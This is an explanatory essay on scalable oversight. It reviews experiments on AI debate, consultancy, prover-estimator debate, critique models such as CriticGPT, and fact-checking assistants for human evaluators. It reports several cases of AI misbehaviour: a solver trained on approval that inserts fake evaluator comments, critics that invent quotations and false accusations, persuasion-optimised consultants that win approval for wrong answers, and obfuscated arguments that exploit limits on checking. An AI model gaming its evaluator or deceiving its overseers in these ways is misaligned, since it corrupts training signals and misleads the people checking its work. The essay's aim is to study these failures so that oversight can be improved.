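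An opponent would expose several of the bad explanations in the earlier cases. If a model says that 100! ends in 20 zeros, its opponent only has to point out that 25 contributes two factors of 5. If it recommends closing the main street and cites four favourable studies, its opponent gains by citing the other three. The invented handbook is harder to expose. The opponent can say that it doesn't exist, but an evaluator who can't look it up has only one model's word against the other's. Irving and colleagues accept that debate works only if debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal, and that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever shows the coin.

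The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, training for approval favours true answers, because false ones lose. The rules alone don't guarantee this outcome, since they also reward a model for talking the evaluator out of a correct answer. Irving and colleagues say that whether the assumption holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In their small experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels.

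### The same pressure in debate and consultancy

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption on language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Each question was about a science-fiction story of roughly 7,000 tokens and had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model with access to the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds, before evaluators who could not read it. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

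Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the evaluator can ask it questions. They assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Each format was limited to 900 words in total.

| Evaluators | Accuracy unaided | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
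| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Even consultancy helped people on average, although half the consultants argued for a wrong answer. The verified quotations probably explain this, since they gave people real evidence about a story they hadn't read. But people did badly when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, and their most common mistake was failing to get the consultant to reveal the quotations that counted against that answer. In debate, the opponent can supply those quotations.

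Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive. A model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to win. Nobody told either model which answer was correct, so the method favored arguments that would win approval, as RLHF does, but without retraining.

To measure the effect, they used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability

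1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Each debater received one rating for arguing for correct answers and another for arguing for wrong ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, the evaluator's accuracy depends only on the difference between these ratings. If a model is rated 100 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the evaluator picks the correct answer 64% of the time. If practice raises both ratings by 50 points, the model is more persuasive but accuracy is still 64%, because the evaluator has to choose one side and the two gains cancel out. Accuracy rises to 76% only if the difference grows to 200.

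Khan and colleagues found that the difference did grow. They rated 20 debaters built from four language models, and those with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when arguing for the correct answer. Evaluators were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

With consultants, accuracy fell instead. Selecting for persuasiveness improved their arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers because of their earlier training, so selection had more room to improve the deceptive arguments. A consultant who always won would leave the evaluator right half the time, the same as guessing.

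So the same pressure for approval helped evaluators under one protocol and misled them under the other. But that trend comes from model evaluators. Khan and colleagues tested human evaluators with debaters and consultants already optimized for persuasion, so the human results don't show how people's accuracy changes as the pressure increases.

When people judged a debate wrongly, it was most often because the debater with the correct answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. An opponent can help the evaluator reject a false answer only if it can explain what is wrong with that answer, and a debater with a true answer still has to defend it well. Penalizing persuasiveness in general would therefore weaken the debater with the correct answer, on whom debate relies.

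### When the evaluator can see everything

Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a story that the evaluators couldn't read, so debate may have helped mainly by giving the evaluators evidence they lacked. They also warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. The mathematician with twenty minutes has the whole proof on the page, so their problem isn't missing evidence.

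Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report that a 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and others found that debate had weak effects or none when evaluators had the same information as debaters. Their own experiment tested when debate helps in that situation. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, then decided whether it agreed. A weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

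This is a fairer comparison than assigned consultancy because nobody forced the consultant to defend an answer it would have rejected. The main measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the evaluator identifies correct and wrong answers.

| Debater and evaluator | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Evaluators that checked the answer themselves, in consultancy and in debate |
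|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers only correct verdicts. In the three pairings where debate helped, it reduced the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left the false rejection rate roughly unchanged. Evaluators therefore became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just stricter. Consultancy had made evaluators agree with the proposer more often whether or not the proposer was right, as the supportive explanations did in the JUPE experiment. On the puzzles, one-sided explanations helped evaluators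 recognize correct solutions but also made them accept more wrong ones.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a useful critic. The critic must be better at spotting wrong answers than the evaluator is when shown only the answer, and the evaluator must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. The gpt-oss evaluator mostly stopped checking the program once a critic had commented on it, and instead summarized what each side had said. Because the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show whether either one alone would be enough.

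The critic's first message produced nearly all of the gain. In the successful pairings, verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time. On code, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate, presumably because the second consultant contributed more advocacy but no independent check.

In the successful pairings, the evaluators' scores came within 3 points of the critic's own. A developer could have done about as well by using the critic's verdict directly. But nobody had trained these critics to win, and the verdict of a critic trained to win may be less trustworthy.

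These results come from only five pairings and depend partly on how the instructions are worded. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added maths problems and instead described the condition as a minimum level of capability in the evaluator.

### People improved, but most models did not

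A second test without hidden text used people as well as models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

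Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a separate group that talked with a consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below 50%. If everyone had guessed at random the second time, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. The reported percentages imply a group of about 92 people, so the final 57.6% is only about one and a half standard errors above guessing. But other participants also read a debate and answered individually before a group discussion. When Carro and colleagues pooled their individual answers with the debate group's, accuracy after debate was 61.3%, which is clearly better than guessing. The advantage over consultancy is less certain because the consultancy group was also small and started from a different level.

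The results for models were mixed:

| Evaluator | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Every model in the table except Gemma started well above the level people reached at the end. These models probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had little to learn from debate and could easily be talked out of a right answer.

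Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold the true or the false general belief. Debate then significantly improved GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%), but not Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. A model that kept the false belief may just have been following the instruction to answer from that viewpoint.

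The paper's title is therefore too broad for models, but its explanation is plausible. Debate helps most when it gives evaluators information they lack, and less when it has to change something they already believe. Carro and colleagues add that the 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and others found that debate could reduce accuracy when the evaluator was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model. Perhaps debate works best when the gap in ability between evaluator and debaters is moderate. People don't fit this pattern neatly, though, because debate helped them even though that gap was presumably large.

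Nobody can measure accuracy on contested questions, but we can still study what makes a debater persuasive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, first recorded which side four models took on 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. The models won more debates when they defended the side they had taken. But when another model compared their arguments, it rated those for the opposite side higher, particularly for clarity and relevance. A clearer argument was not always more persuasive, and neither quality showed which side was right. The evaluator also favoured whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns in each round, although speaking order has no bearing on the merits.

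### Training both sides to win

All of these experiments used existing models as debaters, without retraining them to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that such training could make evaluators more accurate, on reading questions where the text was hidden from them. It did not establish whether the trained model gives better answers, which is what a developer wants.

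Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 by selecting answers instead of training on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and a weaker model scored them. On ten programming problems, selecting the solutions that the weaker model scored highest raised approval but lowered accuracy. When the weaker model also read a critique of each solution, approval fell and accuracy rose. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear further difference. On visual puzzles, however, selecting for approval alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. The main experiments covered only 28 problems, so the results are best treated as a guide to what training might do.

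Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, carried out the training itself at Google DeepMind. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to solve competition maths problems, and a weaker model, Flash Lite, decided whether its answers were correct. The weaker model never changed, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results. They compared two kinds of training:

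- Approval alone: the solver, Alice, earned the share of the evaluator's eight votes that went in her favour.
- Debate: a critic, Bob, first argued against Alice's solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words. Alice earned her share of the votes and Bob earned the rest. The same model played both roles.

When Alice was trained on approval alone, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the evaluator or the critic, and about 90% of her solutions contained them 30% of the way through training. The evaluator's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

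With debate, the evaluator's verdicts stayed about as correlated with the truth as they had been at the start. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for approval alone and 77.3% for training on the true answers. Accuracy under debate then stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so wouldn't know when to stop training on approval.

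Kenton and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem without a critic by having Alice write her solution in short numbered steps, which were meant to be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary approval training and then fell faster. Checkable steps evidently aren't enough if the reward still comes from an evaluator that accepts bad ones. Unlike Kirchner and colleagues, who retrained their verifier between rounds, Kenton and colleagues never retrained their evaluator to correct its mistakes.

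Without a word limit, Bob, the critic, wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the evaluator favoured long arguments. This is induced error in the form of false rejection. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually produce this behaviour unless developers restrict the players. The word limit worked, but it also stops a critic from properly explaining a subtle error, as we would expect from a cap on persuasion.

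Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect. One version of the prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but his reward came only from votes against Alice. He often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. He learned to point out steps Alice had skipped, and also to quibble about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the evaluator by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and the evaluator often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more accurate, although her replies used capital letters and accusations.

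So debate protected the training signal without making the debaters' arguments trustworthy. This may be acceptable if the developer keeps only Alice's solutions, but showing Bob's critiques to users as explanations would be a bad idea.

Kenton and colleagues also tested the founding assumption more directly by freezing Alice and rewarding Bob for getting the evaluator to reach the true verdict, whichever it was. Bob could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for that alone, but was slow to learn to convince the evaluator, even though it had no stake in the outcome. The researchers suspect that the evaluator's votes were too noisy or too hard to change.

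### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob could attack Alice's maths because he could find her mistakes. Larger problems need a different kind of debate, in which the two sides narrow their disagreement until the evaluator can settle it. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are actually 168. She then has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above. Her two counts must add up to 170, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice splits that range the same way, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The evaluator only has to add a few figures and check whether that number is prime.

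This works because Bob can count primes too, so he always knows which half to challenge. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, such debates could settle enormous problems, including who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns. But the proof puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

When debaters have limited computation, Alice can use an obfuscated argument. Suppose she supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is false, and finding it would take more computation than either side has. Bob may know that the conclusion is false, so a step must be wrong, but he has to say which one. If he guesses, he has a 1% chance of being right. If he guesses wrong, the evaluator finds the step he challenged sound, and Alice wins. She doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, so nothing she writes has to be a deliberate lie.

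A true argument with 100 sound steps would look the same, since Bob couldn't find a flaw in it either. Surviving an opponent's attack is therefore no longer evidence that an argument is correct. Clear writing doesn't solve this, because a step can be easy to read and still too hard to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments arose naturally in experiments Beth Barnes described in 2020. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recounts that people debated physics questions in those experiments.

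One solution is to make Alice write out the whole argument in a form people could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols of this kind, in which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation even against an opponent with vastly more. But for a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how every part works and answer every plausible objection in advance.

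Prover-estimator debate keeps the shorter format and changes what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In the example with 100 steps, he can give each step a 99% chance of being true. This allows for one false step somewhere, which is enough to make the argument fail. If neither side can locate a flaw, Alice can't reliably show that any of Bob's estimates is wrong, so Bob wins.

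Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the protocol is sound, meaning that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computation than she does. An honest Alice can also win, but only if she can settle the smaller claims in her argument and the argument is stable, which means that slight changes in the probabilities of those claims don't greatly affect the main claim.

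An argument that needs all 100 of its steps is not stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% could be enough to overturn it. The case for a program that passes many overlapping tests is more likely to be stable, since it can survive doubts about any single test. Alice needs to find only one stable argument for her claim, but some true claims may not have one that she can find, and the protocol then rejects a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these rejections because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. They also think people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend very precisely on many uncertain judgments.

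In a debate, a valid explanation in plain language can still lose if it depends entirely on a long chain of steps that nobody can check easily. For a developer, this adds a requirement separate from style, because to win, the model has to look for a more robust argument, which may be longer or less elegant.

The theory is still changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability. The guarantees assume that people judge the final small claims well enough and that training finds the strategies in the proofs. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first end-to-end test of the protocol, using language models and reinforcement learning on long-context reasoning tasks. They report misaligned incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

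## Giving human evaluators AI assistance

Instead of staging a debate, a developer can give evaluators an assistant that lists an answer's flaws, looks up sources or recommends a verdict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, calls this kind of help "amplified oversight". One danger it is meant to address is a model that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny.

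But the assistant can mislead the evaluator too. Suppose a model answers that 100! ends in 24 zeros, gives no explanation, and the evaluator is about to reject the answer. The assistant can prevent this false rejection by showing how to count the factors of 5, or make it more likely by objecting that there are only twenty multiples of 5.

| | Assistant is right | Assistant is wrong |
|---|---|---|
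| Correct answer | Can prevent a false rejection | Can cause a false rejection |
| Wrong answer | Can prevent a false acceptance | Can cause a false acceptance |

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's advice when that advice is wrong. When the assistant looks for flaws, over-reliance makes evaluators too harsh, so a fall in approval is no better evidence of good judgment than a rise.

### Critiques that find real flaws and invent others

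OpenAI first tested critiques on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary of part of a long text, and showed some of them eight critiques written by a model. For summaries that the model itself had written, the critiques raised the share of summaries in which people found a flaw from 54% to 78%, and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

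These figures can't show whether people noticed real flaws or believed in flaws that weren't there. Saunders and colleagues therefore also used summaries in which the human writer had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded what it was. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with AI help and 27% without. The researchers judged about the same share of critiques valid with help (71%) as without (73%).

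The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Because every summary in this test had a flaw, the test can't measure how often the critiques lowered people's opinion of a good summary.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to criticize computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, recorded them, and rated critiques of the altered programs. Because the contractors knew what was wrong, they could credit critiques for finding real bugs rather than for sounding plausible. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of 50 minutes on each review.

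CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a false one. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone. They invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did alone, but more than people did alone.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had called flawless. When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer with the critique. In 24% of cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably found many real flaws, but nobody had recorded the flaws in advance, so some of the difference may come from reviewers who were convinced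 by false critiques.

Experts can have the same difficulty. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Some marked a criticism correct while admitting they weren't experts in the method it concerned. The study used their verdicts to decide whether a criticism was right, so an objection that was only plausible could count as a real flaw.

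Critiques can also direct attention away from flaws they don't mention. Reviewers surveyed for *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), which covers a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, said AI reviews raised points people would struggle to catch but missed others a person would probably have noticed. An evaluator who checks only the listed points will also miss the flaws the AI missed.

### How explanations lead to over-reliance

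Other assistants recommend a verdict and explain it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested this on beer reviews, book reviews and law-school admission questions (LSAT), with about 100 people in each group. On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were 89% accurate, and those who also saw the words behind the recommendation highlighted were 88% accurate.

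That average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's recommendation made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations made people about five points more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot its mistakes there.

The researchers also tried showing people an argument for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Doubting the AI doesn't help people much if they can't work out the right answer themselves.

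Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared ChatGPT's explanations with the evidence behind them. They asked 80 people to judge claims that others had deliberately made hard to verify. The explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
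|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People were almost equally accurate overall with explanations (74%) and passages (73%), and reading an explanation took one minute instead of two and a half. But people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help.

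When people did resist a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave was that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation listed facts that supported the claim it labeled false. This protection may not last, because the models that Wen and colleagues trained on approval learned to produce consistent arguments for wrong answers.

### Nine kinds of help with fact-checking

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested which parts of an AI assistant's output help human evaluators and which mislead them. The evaluators judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers to users were accurate. The assistant was a fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of usable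 runs that agreed with that verdict.

On all 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was 87.7% accurate and individual people were 75.1% accurate. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was only 60.5% accurate, while a majority vote of several people was 71.3% accurate. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

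They then tried to help people with the 280 difficult sentences. Nine groups each received a different form of help and a tenth worked alone, with about 72 people per group. The main results were:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
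| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | Higher | No significant change |
| Verdict only | Higher | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.

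Only selected evidence significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. It helped people when the AI was right and did not measurably hurt them when the AI was wrong. Search results alone didn't help, so the assistant was apparently useful because it picked out the relevant quotations. The two opposing outputs, a simple form of debate, may have failed to help because they gave people too much to read.

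A verdict combined with reasoning or a confidence score caused over-reliance. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, didn't cause statistically significant over-reliance. But accuracy was still lower in those groups when the AI was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that either is safe.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the over-reliance. Every version of the assistant warned people that it could be misleading. In a further test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for accurate work. People without help then did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67% instead of 61%), but people who saw its reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it.

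The good result for evidence depends on the kind of evidence used. Software guaranteed that every quotation came word for word from a web page, so the assistant couldn't invent a handbook. Even when the assistant's verdict was wrong, its quotations could be accurate and point to the right answer. But an assistant could mislead people without giving a verdict by choosing quotations as selectively as the model that cited only four of the seven studies of street closures.

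### How the benefit faded with practice

Jain and colleagues next collected more judgments from people who saw the selected evidence and took majority votes. These votes were 84.5% accurate on the 280 sentences and brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help.

But practice may explain part of this gain. The 89.3% came from the first round, whereas the evidence experiment was open to everyone who had taken part since. By a third round, individuals working without help were 82.7% accurate on the full set, up from 75.1%. The combined system then did almost as well without help (90.3%) as with evidence (90.5%). The third round had fewer judgments per sentence, so its majority votes aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

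Seeing the assistant's full output, including its confidence, lowered practised people's accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% without help to 70.0%.

### Reasons, evidence or a verdict

Withholding an explanation also leads to more mistakes when the explanation is right. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw its full output without a confidence score were 86% accurate, compared with 79.3% for those who saw only evidence. At those rates, the evidence-only group would make about eleven more mistakes on the 169 sentences the AI judged correctly. Some of these would be false rejections that the assistant could have prevented.

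In the DeepMind study, showing the full output instead of evidence raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when the AI was wrong. If those differences held for other sentences, the full output would give better overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The same calculation comparing explanations with passages in Si and colleagues' study gives a threshold of about 70%.

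An AI being usually right is not enough reason to show evaluators its explanations. If it is much more accurate than the evaluators, developers can use its verdict directly, as Jain and colleagues did for most sentences. People are most useful where the AI is unsure. In those cases, Jain and colleagues' AI was right only 60.5% of the time, well below the break-even point, so evidence is the better choice there, even though explanations might do better on the full set.

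The best kind of help also depends on how people can check the answer. For a factual claim, a source outside the text can settle it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people used a language model to help them answer factual questions that most people get wrong.

| What came with the model's answer | People agreed when it was correct | People agreed when it was wrong |
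|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers, while links raised it for correct answers and lowered it for wrong ones. People opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Many also wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which would be a weakness if the sources were bad, but these sources were real and generally accurate, even when the answer was wrong.

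A logic question is different, because everything needed to answer it is on the page. A good explanation is then an argument the reader can check, like the count of the 5s. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Compared with showing the AI's answer alone, adding explanations written by a language model raised agreement with its correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and raised the share of its wrong answers that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. With explanations, people reached 72.5% accuracy, better than the AI. This is good evidence against the view that explanations only persuade, although the expert-written explanations in the 2020 study brought no such gain on LSAT questions.

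Developers can also show evaluators both evidence and an explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone could open two documents of evidence on the same screen. People used wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. These differences were not significant.

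Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when evidence is available. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that the evidence prevented over-reliance. Explanations also made people less likely to read the evidence. People opened all the documents 83% of the time without an explanation, compared with 55% to 57% with one. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some people took statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable, so evidence can also persuade by its style.

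A developer could reduce this problem by showing the evidence first and the explanation only after the evaluator has given a provisional verdict. But people may then be slow to change their minds, as they were in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues.

### When evaluators share an assistant

Majority votes improve accuracy because people make different mistakes. In the DeepMind study's evidence experiment, individuals were 75.1% accurate on the 280 sentences, while majority votes were 84.5% accurate. If an assistant misleads most evaluators in the same way, voting can't remove the error.

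*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who worked from the same AI critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped the four agree on a fair score, or it may have anchored them to its assessment. We can't tell which from four ratings, and agreement between evaluators is weak evidence of accuracy when they share an assistant.

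This matters more in training than in a single decision. Scattered human mistakes are close to exogenous noise, but a policy can learn to exploit an assistant's consistent mistake, for example by writing the kind of bug that the critic never mentions. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but didn't test this by training models with and without assisted ratings.

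Developers also can't choose a good assistant by asking people which one they found helpful. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory. When it argued for the theory, people rated it as more informative and collaborative and came away trusting AI more.

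An assistant trained on human ratings of its critiques would itself be trained on approval. The planted bugs used to train CriticGPT partly solve this problem, because the people who rate its critiques know about at least one real flaw. They still have to judge its other objections themselves, and planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make naturally.
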